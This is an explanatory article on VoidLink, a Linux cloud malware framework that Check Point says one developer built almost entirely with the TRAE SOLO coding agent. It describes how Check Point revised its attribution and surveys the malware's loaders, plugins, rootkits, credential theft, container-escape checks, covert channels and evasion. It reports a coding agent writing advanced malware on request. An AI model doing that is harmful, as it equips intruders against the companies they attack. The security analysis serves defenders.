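# VoidLink: the Linux cloud malware that Check Point says one developer built with an AI agent

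## What is VoidLink, and which terms does its story need?

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux, a set of malicious programs and management tools that an intruder can extend and use to keep hidden access to cloud servers. The research arm of the security company Check Point first described it in January 2026, in *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), and credited it to developers with a high level of technical skill. A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reported that an AI model had written almost all of it, probably under one person's direction, and that the first working version had taken less than a week. The researchers called it the "first evidently documented case" of truly advanced malware made this way. Security specialists had long expected such malware, but Check Point described most of the AI-written malware they had confirmed until then as poor in quality, the work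 of beginners or close to existing open-source tools. VoidLink, by contrast, had looked like the product of a well-funded team. The press picked up on the contrast at once, for instance in TechRadar's *Hackers have finally made sophisticated AI generated malware*.

### Linux, containers and cloud credentials

A company that uses the cloud rents computing power from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and reaches it over the internet. Many of the rented computers run Linux, an operating system that few people use on their own computers. Even on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, more than two-thirds of the processor cores that customers use run Linux, according to Microsoft's *From open source to agentic systems* (2026). Microsoft 365, GitHub and ChatGPT also depend on it. Malware authors have mostly written for Windows, and Check Point Research thinks that both attackers and defenders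 have tended to overlook Linux. Check Point's *VoidLink*, a plain-language post for customers, presents the malware framework as part of a shift in attackers' attention from Windows to the systems behind cloud services. One framework is weak evidence of a shift, though attackers have an obvious reason to target systems that so many services depend on.

Many cloud applications run in containers, which are isolated packages that hold an application and the files it needs, so that it behaves the same way on any machine. Docker is a program that runs containers. Kubernetes manages many containers across many machines, starting extra copies when demand rises and replacing copies that fail. In a survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project, 82% of container users ran Kubernetes for live services, up from 66% in 2023 (CNCF, 2026). The survey's respondents may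 be keener on Kubernetes than most companies are, but an attacker who learns to work inside it will still find many targets.

An intruder who breaks into a container at first controls only the application inside it. But containers on the same Linux machine normally share the core of its operating system, and a flaw in that core or a careless setting can let the intruder reach the machine itself, and from there its other containers. Kubernetes also commonly gives containers a token, a piece of data that a program presents in place of a password. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing points out that such a token can give access to the whole cluster of machines that Kubernetes manages.

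A credential is anything that proves an identity to a computer, such as a password, token or cryptographic key. Credentials are especially important in the cloud because the rightful owner also works remotely, creating servers, copying databases and deleting backups by sending instructions over the internet with a valid credential attached. A thief with the same credential can send the same instructions. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, describes how attackers use stolen logins to enter one cloud environment and then reach others that hold more sensitive material. It estimates that companies keep 60% of their data in the cloud.

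In the second half of 2025, attackers on Google's own cloud got in through flaws in third-party software in 44.5% of cases and through weak or absent credentials in 27.2%, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. Expert Insights' *83% of Breaches Now Tied to Account Compromise, Google Warns* (2026) reports that the same research found compromised identities in 83% of intrusions into cloud services and online software. The first two figures cover only how attackers got in, while the 83% covers any intrusion in which a compromised account played a part.

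Mitchell (2026), in *Google report warns identity is weak link in cloud*, says a central finding of Google's report is that attackers are moving away from traditional malware as the main route into the cloud. They log in with real credentials and use the cloud's own tools. This complicates the view of VoidLink as the future of cloud attacks, since an intruder with valid credentials may need no malware to get in. Malware such as VoidLink is useful afterwards, for collecting more credentials from the infected machine and for keeping a way back in once the owner has changed the first password.

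### An imagined intrusion, from first access to long-term presence

Suppose a company sells concert tickets from a few rented Linux servers. One server runs outdated web software with a known flaw, and an intruder uses the flaw to run their own program on it. This is first access, and the intruder could lose it as soon as the company fixes the flaw.

The intruder first runs a loader, a small program that fetches and starts a larger one. VoidLink uses two loaders in succession. Each is about nine kilobytes, while the program they deliver is 1.2 megabytes, according to *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) by Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software. A very small file attracts less scrutiny and leaves fewer traces.

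The larger program is the implant, which runs on the victim's machine and carries out commands from the attacker's command-and-control server, or C2 server. That server also receives whatever the implant steals. The implant usually starts the contact, connecting to the C2 server every so often to collect any new task and return the results of the last one. Companies tend to guard incoming connections more strictly than outgoing ones, and a busy ticket shop makes outgoing web requests all day, so one more does not stand out. With VoidLink, the attacker uses a web page that lists the implants under their control and the tasks they can assign.

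Our intruder now wants the password to the customer database. The implant doesn't need a built-in tool for this, because the intruder can have the C2 server send it a plugin, a module that adds one ability to the implant while it is running. Next week a different plugin might map the company's internal network. Check Point Research counted 37 plugins in VoidLink's control page, which also had a place to upload new ones. These plugins are the main reason for calling VoidLink a framework and not just a program. Cobalt Strike, an earlier commercial product that companies use to test their own defences, works in a similar way, and ransomware gangs have widely abused it. Check Point thinks Cobalt Strike probably served as VoidLink's model.

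An administrator at the ticket company may eventually check which programs are running on the server. The tool that lists them gets all its information about them from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware, files, processes (running programs) and network connections. A rootkit is software that exploits this dependence to hide an intruder's files, processes or connections from the system's owner. Some rootkits interfere with the administrator's tools. Others work inside the kernel and remove the implant from the information the kernel returns, so even a tool that works correctly prints a false list.

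A rootkit can get into the Linux kernel through two features that also have legitimate uses: kernel modules and eBPF. A kernel module is code that an administrator loads into the kernel to extend it, for example to support a new device. eBPF, which was made for monitoring and networking, runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. Security products often rely on eBPF, which makes it awkward to switch off. VoidLink has rootkits of both types and chooses between them based on the version of Linux it finds.

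Then the server restarts after an update. This would erase an implant that existed only in memory, so the intruder has already changed the system to start it again automatically. Security people call this persistence. The intruder has also used a stolen key to log in to a second server, and then to the computer of one of the company's programmers. Access to that computer could affect people who aren't the ticket company's customers, because someone who can alter a company's source code can plant malware in software that other companies install. VoidLink collects credentials for Git, the system in which many programmers store their code, and Check Point Research took this as a sign that software engineers might be among its targets. The intruder still has access to all three machines after the ticket company repairs the flaw that let them in.

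In February 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, described how a group of attackers it named UAT-9921 uses VoidLink. According to Talos, the group gets in with credentials it already holds or through flaws in server software, then installs the VoidLink implant and uses the captured machines to look for others. Talos could not rule out that some or all of this was a red-team exercise, a mock attack that an organisation orders against itself. No one has established how UAT-9921 is related to VoidLink's developer.

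### Chatbots, coding agents and TRAE SOLO

The other terms come from programming. Programmers usually work in a development environment, an application that combines a text editor with tools for running and testing code. An AI programming environment adds a language model, and how much the model can do without further instructions matters most.

Suppose a programmer at the same ticket company wants the website to refuse orders for concerts that have already happened. With a chatbot, the programmer describes the problem, receives a snippet of code, pastes it into the right file and runs the program. When it fails, the programmer copies the error message into the chat, receives a corrected snippet and tries again. The model receives only what the programmer pastes in, and the programmer does all the work between one answer and the next.

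A coding agent takes over those steps. It is an AI model that writes, runs, tests and corrects code with little supervision. Given the same request, it can find the right file, make the change, run the program, read the error message and keep going until the tests pass. This saves a few minutes on a ten-line change and far more time on a program of tens of thousands of lines, because hundreds of correct snippets still have to be fitted together to make a working system, and an agent can do much of that work.

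According to Check Point Research, the VoidLink developer used TRAE SOLO. TRAE is an AI programming environment from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and SOLO is its paid agent mode. In the ordinary mode, the agent stays in a chat panel beside the code. TRAE advertises that in SOLO mode the agent handles everything from the first requirements to the finished product "without human intervention". freeCodeCamp, a programming school that has published a course on TRAE, describes developers who hand over whole phases of the work and supervise the outcome. That is closer to Check Point Research's account of VoidLink, in which the developer set the direction and reviewed the results while the agent wrote the code.

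The tool was ordinary. Like Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, it was an agent that builds and tests software from written instructions. Legitimate software development was already moving from chat-style help to such agents through 2025, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). Most people on criminal forums had not made that move and still asked models for malware as if typing into a search engine. But forums reveal little about skilled attackers because, as Check Point Research concedes, the more capable ones leave far fewer traces there.

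### Who examined what

Almost everything publicly known about VoidLink comes from five organisations: Check Point, Sysdig, Ontinue, Cisco Talos and Elastic, a software company whose researchers published *Illuminating VoidLink*, a study of the rootkit. They had different material to work from, so they could learn different things. Source code is the text that a programmer or a model writes. A compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions, and usually discards the comments and much else that might show how the work was done. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from a binary about what a program does, but not much about who wrote it. Planning files are better evidence of who wrote the program, and only intrusions can show how anybody used it.

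| Analysis | Date | Material examined | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research, first report | 13 January 2026 | Binaries and the control page | Threat detection and protection for computers |
| Sysdig | 16 January 2026 | Binaries, including one with rootkit source code packed inside | Cloud security monitoring |
| Check Point Research, second report | 20 January 2026 | Leaked planning files and source code | As above |
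| Downing, for Ontinue | 9 February 2026 | One implant binary | Managed detection and response |
| Cisco Talos | 10 February 2026 | Intrusions, and the framework used in them | Network security and malware defence |
| Elastic Security Labs | After Check Point's second report | Source code, binaries and installation scripts for the rootkit | Security software |

(The date of the Ontinue analysis comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*.)

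All five companies sell security products or services, and several of the analyses end with a list of the company's own products that detect VoidLink. Security companies gain when a threat looks new and alarming, which is a reason for caution about phrases like "a new era". There is much less reason to doubt statements about what a particular file contains, because Check Point published digital fingerprints of its samples, which competitors can use to identify the same files and check those statements.

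The implant that Downing took apart has the same fingerprint as one on Check Point Research's list, so those two analyses are separate readings of the same file. Sysdig also began its work after Check Point's announcement. Elastic Security Labs found its own collection of files and attributes it to the same Chinese-speaking author because the language of the comments and the use of Alibaba's cloud both match. That evidence is suggestive but would also fit other people. Only Check Point Research has described the planning files first-hand, and most of the case for a single developer and a one-week build depends on those files.

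## How was VoidLink found, and why did Check Point change its account?

Check Point found VoidLink on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file to be scanned by dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal keeps the files, and security companies search them for malware they haven't seen before. Someone had submitted a compiled copy of VoidLink by 4 December 2025, and Check Point Research says its work began with that upload. The project's earliest planning file was a week old at the time.

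Pedro Drimel, who leads the cybercrime team at Check Point Research, and Sven Rath, who spotted the file, described the discovery on the podcast Cybersecurity Today on 24 January 2026. Rath had joined a few months earlier from red-team work, where he had written malware to imitate attackers. He was looking for something interesting on Linux, using a search rule that picked out files with rootkit components. A few files matched each day, mostly open-source malware that someone had compiled and uploaded. He noticed VoidLink because its author had used Zig, a fairly new programming language that is unusual in malware. It also contained several rootkits, a plugin system, tools for moving through clouds and containers, and code for evading security products, which Rath would have expected on Windows but not on Linux. He saw no new techniques but thought the engineering was very good.

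A line of text inside the file gave the version as 3.0, so Rath assumed he had found a large, established framework that nobody had written about. A developer can type in any version number, but this one fitted the quality of the code.

The upload didn't mean that VoidLink had infected anyone, because malware developers also use VirusTotal to see how many antivirus engines detect their latest version. Rath thought the developer could well have submitted the file but couldn't rule out a victim or someone who had found it online. The date makes the developer more likely. If Check Point's chronology is right, the project was about a week old, which left little time for the malware to infect someone who then noticed it and uploaded it.

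In December, Check Point identified a small cluster of related samples. Many still contained debug symbols, which are function names and other labels that help programmers trace faults. Malware authors usually remove them because they make a program much easier to analyze. Check Point Research took their presence as a sign that the work was unfinished. Rath later suggested that the coding agent had treated the project as ordinary software, in which such labels do no harm, and both explanations may be true.

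Each implant must contain the address of its C2 server, and Rath found that he could download new builds of VoidLink from that server. Each day's build had new features, and he could barely keep his notes up to date. Before leaving for a two-week Christmas holiday, he asked the company's threat-intelligence team to watch the server. He spent the holiday hoping that nobody else would publish first.

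### The report of 13 January

On 13 January 2026, Check Point Research published a mostly technical description of VoidLink, with brief comments on who had made it. It wrote that the framework appeared to come from "Chinese-affiliated developers" whose exact affiliation was unclear. It credited them with a strong command of the programming languages Go, Zig and C and of React, a toolkit for building web pages, as well as a deep knowledge of operating systems. The design and thorough documentation suggested a commercial purpose, but Check Point couldn't tell whether the developers meant to sell VoidLink to legitimate security testers, to criminals or to a single customer. It had seen no infections.

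The company's post for customers was less restrained. In it, Check Point Research described a level of planning and investment usually associated with professional attackers, and headed one section "Signs of a professional operation". It also changed "developers" to "threat actors", the security industry's term for attackers, and The Hacker News (2026) repeated that term the same day. The evidence for a Chinese connection included a control page in Chinese, which is a reasonable clue to the language of its builders or intended users but little evidence of whom they worked for.

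Drimel said on the podcast that at this stage the team had considered whether VoidLink was a new commercial competitor to existing attack frameworks. Because the malware was so advanced, they had also considered a link to a nation state.

### The open directory

Check Point probably already had much of the material that would overturn this account. Rath recalled on Cybersecurity Today that when he came back from his holiday, his colleagues had access to the control page and had copied the source code, 37 plugins and the framework's documentation. The developer had made two mistakes. The control page was briefly open without a password, and the server had an open directory, which let visitors see a list of its files and download any of them.

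Check Point has not published the dates when the server was open. But its report of 13 January includes pictures of the control page, counts the 37 plugins and mentions the documentation, so the company very likely had some of the leaked files by then. Drimel remembered the order slightly differently, saying that AI "fooled us" before the team had access to the rest of the source code. The files may have arrived in batches, or the researchers may have had them for a while before reading them closely.

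The planning files at first reinforced the mistake. They described three development teams and more than 30 weeks of work, and Rath said he and his colleagues took this for a real team's schedule. When they compared the schedule with the builds Rath had been downloading, they found that the malware was gaining features far faster than the plan allowed. The earliest plan was dated 27 November, and a test file from the server dated a week later, 4 December, described a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

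The mismatch alone did not prove that AI was involved, because a manager could have padded the schedule or somebody could have written the plan after much of the work was done. Check Point found a better explanation in files from TRAE, the AI programming environment. TRAE automatically saves helper files that preserve parts of the user's instructions to the agent, and the developer had apparently copied these to the server with the source code. Check Point Research concluded that an AI model had written the plan, including its three fictional teams, and that the developer had then probably given it to the agent as instructions for building the malware.

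Others also looked at VoidLink that week. Check Point thanks an outside researcher, known online as @huairenWRLD, who began investigating after the 13 January report and worked with the company, but it doesn't say what this person contributed. Elastic Security Labs also obtained some of the source code.

Sysdig publicly raised the possibility of AI before Check Point did. On 16 January it put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%, based on the malware and not the planning files. It thought the author was most likely a skilled Chinese-speaking developer who supplied the architecture and security knowledge and used AI to speed up the routine parts. The Hacker News (2026) credits Sysdig with being first to point to a language model. Check Point's report of 20 January doesn't mention Sysdig's estimate. In March Check Point Research wrote that the AI involvement had been "invisible" until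 the developer's security failure exposed it. That is too strong, because Sysdig had already published its estimate, although Sysdig had described AI as an assistant and Check Point's files pointed to a much larger role.

### What Check Point withdrew and what it kept

Check Point Research published its new account on 20 January, a week after the original. Check Point lists the accompanying post for customers under 19 January. The table compares the two accounts, including the posts for customers.

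| Subject | 13 January | 20 January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | "Developers", in the plural | "Likely" one person | Withdrawn |
| Who wrote the code | No mention of AI | AI, "almost entirely" | New |
| Purpose | Probably commercial | Not discussed | Dropped |
| Connection to China | Chinese-affiliated developers | Planning files in Chinese | No new claim about affiliation |
| Human skill | High, across several languages | A capable developer directing AI | Kept, with a different role |
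| Quality of the malware | Far above typical Linux malware | "Truly advanced" | Kept |
| Infections | None observed | Not used against victims | Kept, in firmer words |

Check Point gave little explanation for dropping the idea that VoidLink may have had a commercial purpose. In a statement in Calcalist's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, the company says it first believed that a well-resourced organisation was behind the malware, perhaps for commercial use or espionage, and adds, "This was not the case." Finding a single author rules out the organisation but not the commercial purpose, since one person can also write malware to sell or build it for a customer. The leaked files seem to have changed Check Point's view of how VoidLink was made more than they clarified what it was for.

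On 13 January, Check Point had also treated the use of Go, Zig and C as evidence of broad expertise. That evidence is now much weaker, because the planning files assigned one of these languages to each of the three supposed teams, and a coding agent could have followed that division even if the developer was not fluent in all three. Check Point still regards the developer as skilled, but for a different reason. Rath argued on Cybersecurity Today that a person needs to know Linux, malware and system design to specify a framework like this, even when a model writes the code.

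Check Point's view of the developer's links to China changed less. Eli Smadja, a group manager at Check Point Research, told Calcalist that the developer probably had ties to the country. The Chinese-language planning files and the use of a ByteDance product fit this, but neither connects the developer to the Chinese government.

In its 13 January report, Check Point said it had observed no infections. A week later it told customers that VoidLink "was not deployed against victims", without publishing evidence for the firmer claim. That claim soon looked doubtful, because in February Cisco Talos reported victims, apparently of an earlier version, dating back to September 2025.

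### The hedges and how they faded

In its 20 January report, Check Point Research expressed more confidence that AI did most of the work on VoidLink than that only one person was involved. It wrote that AI had authored the malware "almost entirely", "likely" under one individual's direction. It also said the leaked files gave "clear evidence" that AI-driven development had "predominantly" produced VoidLink, which is a weaker claim than "almost entirely" because it could still be true if a person had written a quarter of the program. Check Point Research also used "likely" for the late-November start and for the idea that the model followed the plan from beginning to end.

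Check Point's post for customers used softer language in places, calling VoidLink "one of the first known examples" of advanced malware "largely generated" with AI, while the research report called it the first documented case. Smadja's statement to The Hacker News referred to "what appears to be a single actor", but the statement in Calcalist, published the same day as the research report, said without that qualification that a single actor had built it. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal* put the development time at four weeks, a figure not in Check Point's report.

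Over the following months most of the qualifications disappeared. On the podcast Rath was "pretty much sure" that there was one developer and described the malware as completely written by AI. In March Check Point Research stated that a single developer had built VoidLink, although it cited the same leaked files as before. *Spec-driven malware* (Rath, 2026), the summary of a conference talk in October, called VoidLink "fully end-to-end AI-generated". The January wording is the better guide for outside readers because it appeared alongside the most detailed description of the evidence. Check Point's researchers may well have grown more confident as they studied their material, which includes files they haven't published.

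Check Point's account of its original mistake also changed. In March, Check Point Research recalled that it had first thought VoidLink was the product of a coordinated team working intensively for months. Its report of 13 January gives neither a team size nor a development time, and even notes how quickly the samples were changing. Drimel's recollections suggest that the researchers did believe a big group was behind VoidLink but didn't say so as plainly in the report.

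ByteDance does not appear to have commented publicly on VoidLink. The articles in The Hacker News and Calcalist both name TRAE SOLO, but neither quotes the company or mentions asking it for comment. A response could be useful, because Rath said Check Point didn't know which AI model the developer had used through TRAE. ByteDance may be able to identify the model, and since SOLO is a paid product, it may also have a record of the customer.

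## What can VoidLink do on a compromised cloud server?

Once VoidLink runs on a Linux server, its operator can copy files, run programs, steal passwords and keys, map the surrounding network, look for ways to escape a container and log in to other machines. Most of these abilities come from plugins. Cisco Talos found that the implant is written in Zig, the plugins in C and the control server in Go, which matches the three supposed teams in the planning files. Sysdig considers the individual techniques well documented and was more impressed by how effectively they fit together.

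### The loaders and the core

Linux normally starts a program by copying its file from disk into memory. VoidLink's first loader instead downloads a second loader from the C2 server and runs it directly in memory, without saving it to disk. The second loader does the same with the implant, so antivirus software that only scans files won't find the implant. The second loader can also resume an interrupted download of the much larger implant, according to Sysdig.

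Three plugins bring the implant back after a restart. One registers it as a system service, one schedules it as a recurring job, and one attaches it to other programs so that it starts when they do. All three have to change something on the disk, and Sysdig also lists several temporary files that VoidLink can leave there. An implant that leaves nothing on the disk can't survive a restart unaided, so Cisco goes too far when it describes the malware as designed for "fileless, invisible persistence" in a post that promotes one of its own security products.

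When the implant starts, it loads four core modules, which Downing identified in the file he took apart. One passes the operator's commands to the right part of the implant, another inserts code into running programs, a third hides the implant, and the fourth checks for the debugging tools that analysts use. The implant then records the machine's cloud provider, kernel version and security products, and adjusts its behaviour to what it finds.

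### Plugins and long stays

A VoidLink plugin is a small piece of compiled code that the implant loads and runs in its own memory. The implant provides every plugin with the same functions for common jobs, such as reading a file, opening a network connection or sending a message to the operator's screen, so plugins can stay small and take less work to write. According to Talos, the operator's server can also compile a plugin on demand to suit the victim's variety of Linux. Talos expects that attackers will eventually connect an AI agent to a system like this to write missing tools during an intrusion, but it saw no sign that UAT-9921 used AI in its intrusions.

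The design suits an attacker who plans to stay for months, because the attacker's needs change. By the third month, the intruder at the ticket company might want only the newest customer records. Check Point Research explains in its post for customers that operators can load, swap or remove plugins without altering the implant. If security products start detecting one plugin, the operator can replace only that one. Breaking in again with a new implant would be riskier, since the company may have fixed the original flaw by then.

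Plugins also limit what a defender can learn. A defender who captures the implant gets the core but may not get tools that the intruder used earlier and then removed. However, the implant has to reach its server to receive new tools, so if the company cuts that connection, the intruder has only the tools already on the machine.

Check Point Research lists 35 plugins in the appendix to its first report. The table puts each of them in one group.

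| Purpose | Plugins | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the machine and network | 10 | List users, running programs, disks and nearby machines, and test which network services respond |
| Stealing credentials | 7 | Collect login keys, stored passwords, browser data and access tokens |
| Containers | 3 | Explore a Kubernetes cluster and look for ways out of a container |
| Surviving a restart | 3 | Start the implant again automatically |
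| Removing evidence | 3 | Edit logs and command histories, and change the dates on files |
| Reaching other machines | 3 | Log in to known machines and carry traffic through the infected one |
| Remote control | 2 | Give the operator a command line and a file manager |
| Gaining higher privileges | 1 | Exploit a known Linux flaw, though this copy wouldn't work |
| Tests and demonstrations | 3 | Do nothing, or report a few basic details |

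The control panel offered 37 plugins, two more than the appendix. Check Point doesn't explain the difference, but it describes the appendix as a list of the plugins it analysed, so it may not have examined the other two. Both counts slightly overstate the number of distinct tools. Three of the 35 plugins in the appendix are "stealth" versions of others on the list, with the same or nearly the same description. Excluding those, the test plugins and the exploit that wouldn't work leaves 28 distinct tools.

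The most aggressive plugin is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It uses SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine. Linux computers usually keep a list of the machines they have connected to over SSH, and the worm tries to log in to each one. It works slowly to attract less attention. Administrators often connect to many servers from one computer, so an infection there could reach many of those servers.

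### The debt to Cobalt Strike

Check Point compares VoidLink to Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for authorised attack tests, mainly because of the plugins. Cobalt Strike's implant is called Beacon. The product's manual, HelpSystems' *Beacon Object Files*, defines a Beacon Object File as a compiled C program that runs inside Beacon and uses Beacon's own functions. Object files run in Beacon's existing process, whereas Cobalt Strike's other ways of adding tools start a new process for each action and insert code into it, which gives security software more to detect.

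VoidLink's plugins work in much the same way. According to Sysdig's analysis, their interface is labelled "BeaconAPI". The label also suggests that Cobalt Strike was the model, but it isn't conclusive, because security people also use "beacon" for any implant that regularly contacts its server.

A shared design is weak evidence of the developer's intentions. In a thesis, Schmidt (2025) explored how to add Cobalt Strike's plugin type to an implant for Mythic, an open-source alternative that doesn't support it by default. Security testers have good reasons to want this feature, so its presence in VoidLink would fit a testing product as well as a criminal one.

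### Recognising the cloud and stealing its credentials

A cloud provider usually runs an internal service that supplies each rented server with information about itself, which ordinary software uses for configuration. VoidLink uses this service to detect whether it is running on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Azure, Alibaba Cloud or Tencent Cloud. Check Point Research found plans to add Huawei, DigitalOcean and Vultr. Once VoidLink has identified the provider, it retrieves the server's region, identification number and type, according to Downing. These details help an operator with many infected machines decide which ones to focus on.

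VoidLink collects many kinds of credentials. Downing's list includes SSH keys, saved Git logins, browser passwords, the tokens that Kubernetes gives to containers, and command histories, which sometimes contain passwords that administrators typed by mistake. Other plugins search the arguments of running programs and the system keyring, a protected store for passwords.

The evidence that VoidLink steals keys to cloud accounts is uneven, and much less clear than the evidence that it recognises five cloud providers. For AWS, Downing found that the implant looks for access keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. The two Google Cloud variables he lists hold only a project name and a region, which wouldn't let a thief log in. For Alibaba and Tencent, he describes only how the implant recognises them. One plugin searches environment variables for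 any keys and tokens, so it could pick up credentials for any provider.

On AWS, a company can assign a role to a server, which then gets temporary credentials from the information service, so nobody has to store a permanent key on the machine. Downing's summary names the information services as a source of stolen credentials, but his detailed findings show that the implant doesn't request these role credentials from AWS. This version would therefore find less to steal on servers that use roles and hold no permanent keys.

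### Looking for a way out of the container

VoidLink also checks whether it is inside a container. Check Point names Docker and Kubernetes, and Downing adds Podman, another program for running containers.

One plugin tries known ways of breaking out of Docker and reports the results to the server. Another looks for ways to escape or gain more privileges in Kubernetes, and a third lists the parts of the cluster that the intruder can already reach. Sysdig says the first two likely check for problems such as containers with far more rights than they need, host folders shared with a container, and tokens that grant too much access. These details are partly an informed guess based on how such tools usually work.

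Most of these openings are mistakes in how a company has set up its containers, and VoidLink automates the search for them. On a well-configured system with an up-to-date kernel, the plugins might find nothing. Cisco, citing the software company Red Hat, reports that nearly 90% of organisations had at least one Kubernetes security incident in the previous year. That figure covers incidents of any kind, so it doesn't measure how often an escape would succeed, but it suggests that mistakes are common.

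### The control panel

The operator controls all this from a website with a Chinese interface. Its menu has three parts, according to Check Point Research. The first contains the list of implants, a command line and a builder for new implants. The second covers the stages of an attack, with pages for exploring a system, stealing credentials, surviving a restart, moving to other machines and wiping evidence. The third has pages for files, plugins, tasks and network tunnels.

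The operator uses the builder to choose a new implant's abilities, how cautiously it operates and how often it contacts the operator's server. More frequent contact lets the operator work faster but is easier to notice. The operator can change these settings later without reinstalling the implant. Because much of the work is choosing from menus, a person could probably run parts of an intrusion with VoidLink without being able to write any of its code. They would still need experience to decide what to steal and to understand the results.

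Talos reports two features that Check Point's description of the panel doesn't mention. VoidLink records every action its users take, and it has three kinds of account: "SuperAdmin", "Operator" and "Viewer". A viewer can presumably follow an operation without taking part. Talos says such permissions are rare in similar frameworks and crucial when an operation needs legal or corporate oversight. It calls VoidLink "defense contractor grade" partly for this reason.

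If one person built VoidLink with an agent, the three account types are weak evidence that any organisation was waiting to use them. Accounts with different permissions and a log of actions are standard in business software, and a coding agent could have added them because the plan included a professional administration page. These features would also suit professional security testers, who may have to show a client exactly what they did, or a criminal group whose leader doesn't trust its members.

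### Getting messages in and out

VoidLink can communicate through ordinary web requests or a WebSocket, a web connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. It can also hide messages in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, or in ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" messages that test whether a machine is reachable. A layer that the developer named VoidStream encrypts messages and puts them into a common format, so the rest of the implant can work the same way over any channel.

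Having several channels helps VoidLink when a company blocks one of them. Sysdig found a setting that switches the running implant between web requests, WebSocket and ICMP. The rootkit also accepts commands hidden in incoming pings. According to Elastic Security Labs, it does this without opening a port, where a program would visibly wait for connections, and it sends no reply. An operator who has lost the normal connection can use these pings to hide a process or make the malware erase itself, but can't get stolen data out this way because the rootkit doesn't reply.

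Encryption stops a company's network monitors from reading VoidLink's messages, but unexplained encrypted data might itself attract attention, so VoidLink also makes its traffic look ordinary. Check Point Research found that it can disguise stolen files and messages as images, the scripts and style sheets that web pages load, or routine exchanges between a website and its server. Downing also found fake cookies, which imitate the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise returning visitors. The disguise doesn't change where the traffic goes, so a database server that suddenly starts fetching images from an unfamiliar address still looks odd to anyone who checks.

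VoidLink has code that lets infected machines pass messages to one another. If a company keeps its database server off the internet for security, an implant on the web server could relay orders to the database server and send back the results. Talos describes this as a way around network restrictions, but Check Point found the feature unfinished in its samples.

### What the design suggests about targets

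Check Point Research concludes that VoidLink is meant for quiet, long-term access, surveillance and data collection. The plugin list supports this, since none of the 35 plugins encrypts files for ransom or mines cryptocurrency, two common ways to make money from a hacked server. But an operator could upload a plugin for either purpose, so the list only shows what the developer built first.

VoidLink resembles Cobalt Strike and keeps audit logs, which would fit authorised testing, and Talos could not rule out that the intrusions it saw were exercises. The plugins that edit a server's logs or spread as a worm fit less well. Testers usually want their client to be able to study the attack afterwards, which edited logs make harder, and a worm could spread to machines the client never agreed to include. A realistic exercise may imitate both, however, so neither settles the question.

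The choice of clouds is weak evidence of which countries the developer had in mind. The three large American providers are obvious choices for almost any attacker. The developer also supported Alibaba and Tencent and planned to add Huawei. They may have expected to encounter Chinese clouds too, or may have tested the malware on the services most readily available to them. Alibaba and Tencent also have customers outside China.

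Check Point's suggestion that software engineers could be a target has somewhat better support. Besides Git logins, VoidLink steals data from Chrome and Firefox, which few people use on a server. Talos noticed that it has many plugins for Linux desktops, which is unusual in malware. Many of the people who use Linux desktops are programmers and system administrators, whose machines often hold the keys to a company's servers.

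This is still an inference from what the malware can steal. Many servers also store Git logins because they download code automatically, and a developer who asked an agent for a complete set of credential tools would probably get a browser plugin whether or not anyone needed it. The intrusions Talos studied are only limited evidence for the inference. The victims were mainly technology companies, with some in financial services, but the attackers also scanned large blocks of network addresses. Talos took the scanning and VoidLink's general cloud features as signs that the group had no specific targets.

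An attack through a programmer's computer could still do a lot of damage. Trend Micro describes an unrelated campaign by a group it calls Void Dokkaebi, in which malware spreads from one developer's infected code repository to other developers who use it. By March 2026, Trend Micro had found more than 750 infected repositories. VoidLink could steal the logins needed to begin such a campaign, but none of its 35 listed plugins inserts malware into source code, and Talos did not report UAT-9921 trying this.

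## How does VoidLink hide, and how can defenders find it?

VoidLink adjusts its behaviour to the security products it finds and uses rootkits to hide from administrators. Its strongest rootkits need kernel access, so VoidLink loses much of its ability to hide if the kernel blocks unknown code.

### Adapting to security software

Sysdig found that the implant looks for security products by checking the names of running programs and the folders where such products are normally installed. Its list covers 11 products, including commercial ones such as CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, free tools, and Alibaba's server protection. This kind of check can easily miss a product. Sysdig's free monitoring tool is on the list, but the company's commercial product runs under a different name.

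According to Check Point Research, the implant then combines the results with data on the kernel's own protections, calculates a risk score and suggests a strategy, to which its other parts adjust. For example, it scans the victim's network more slowly from a closely monitored machine, because hundreds of connections in a few seconds might set off an alarm.

VoidLink also records how busy the machine normally is and times its messages to the C2 server accordingly, and it can limit them to working hours. On the ticket company's server, a message that might be the only one at three in the morning would be one of thousands at three in the afternoon.

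VoidLink is designed to contact its server less often when security software is present, but it isn't clear that it does. Sysdig's reading of the machine code shows that the implant's timing depends only on whether it has found any security product. If it has, it switches to a cautious mode with a longer maximum wait between messages and more random variation. But the basic wait is shorter in this mode than in the normal mode, where it is longer than the supposed maximum. Sysdig may have mislabelled a value, or the malware may contain a mistake.

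The implant also resists analysis. Check Point Research found that it can keep parts of its code encrypted in memory except while they are running, so a memory scan finds less. If it detects tampering, it deletes itself. It also overwrites the files it removes with random data, which makes them much harder to recover. Experimenting on an infected server could therefore destroy evidence, so defenders would do better to copy the server's memory and disk first.

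### Three places to change the answer

When the administrator at the ticket company lists the running programs, the listing tool normally gets the information from the kernel through a shared library, a collection of common functions that many Linux programs use. VoidLink has rootkits that can change that information at different points along this route.

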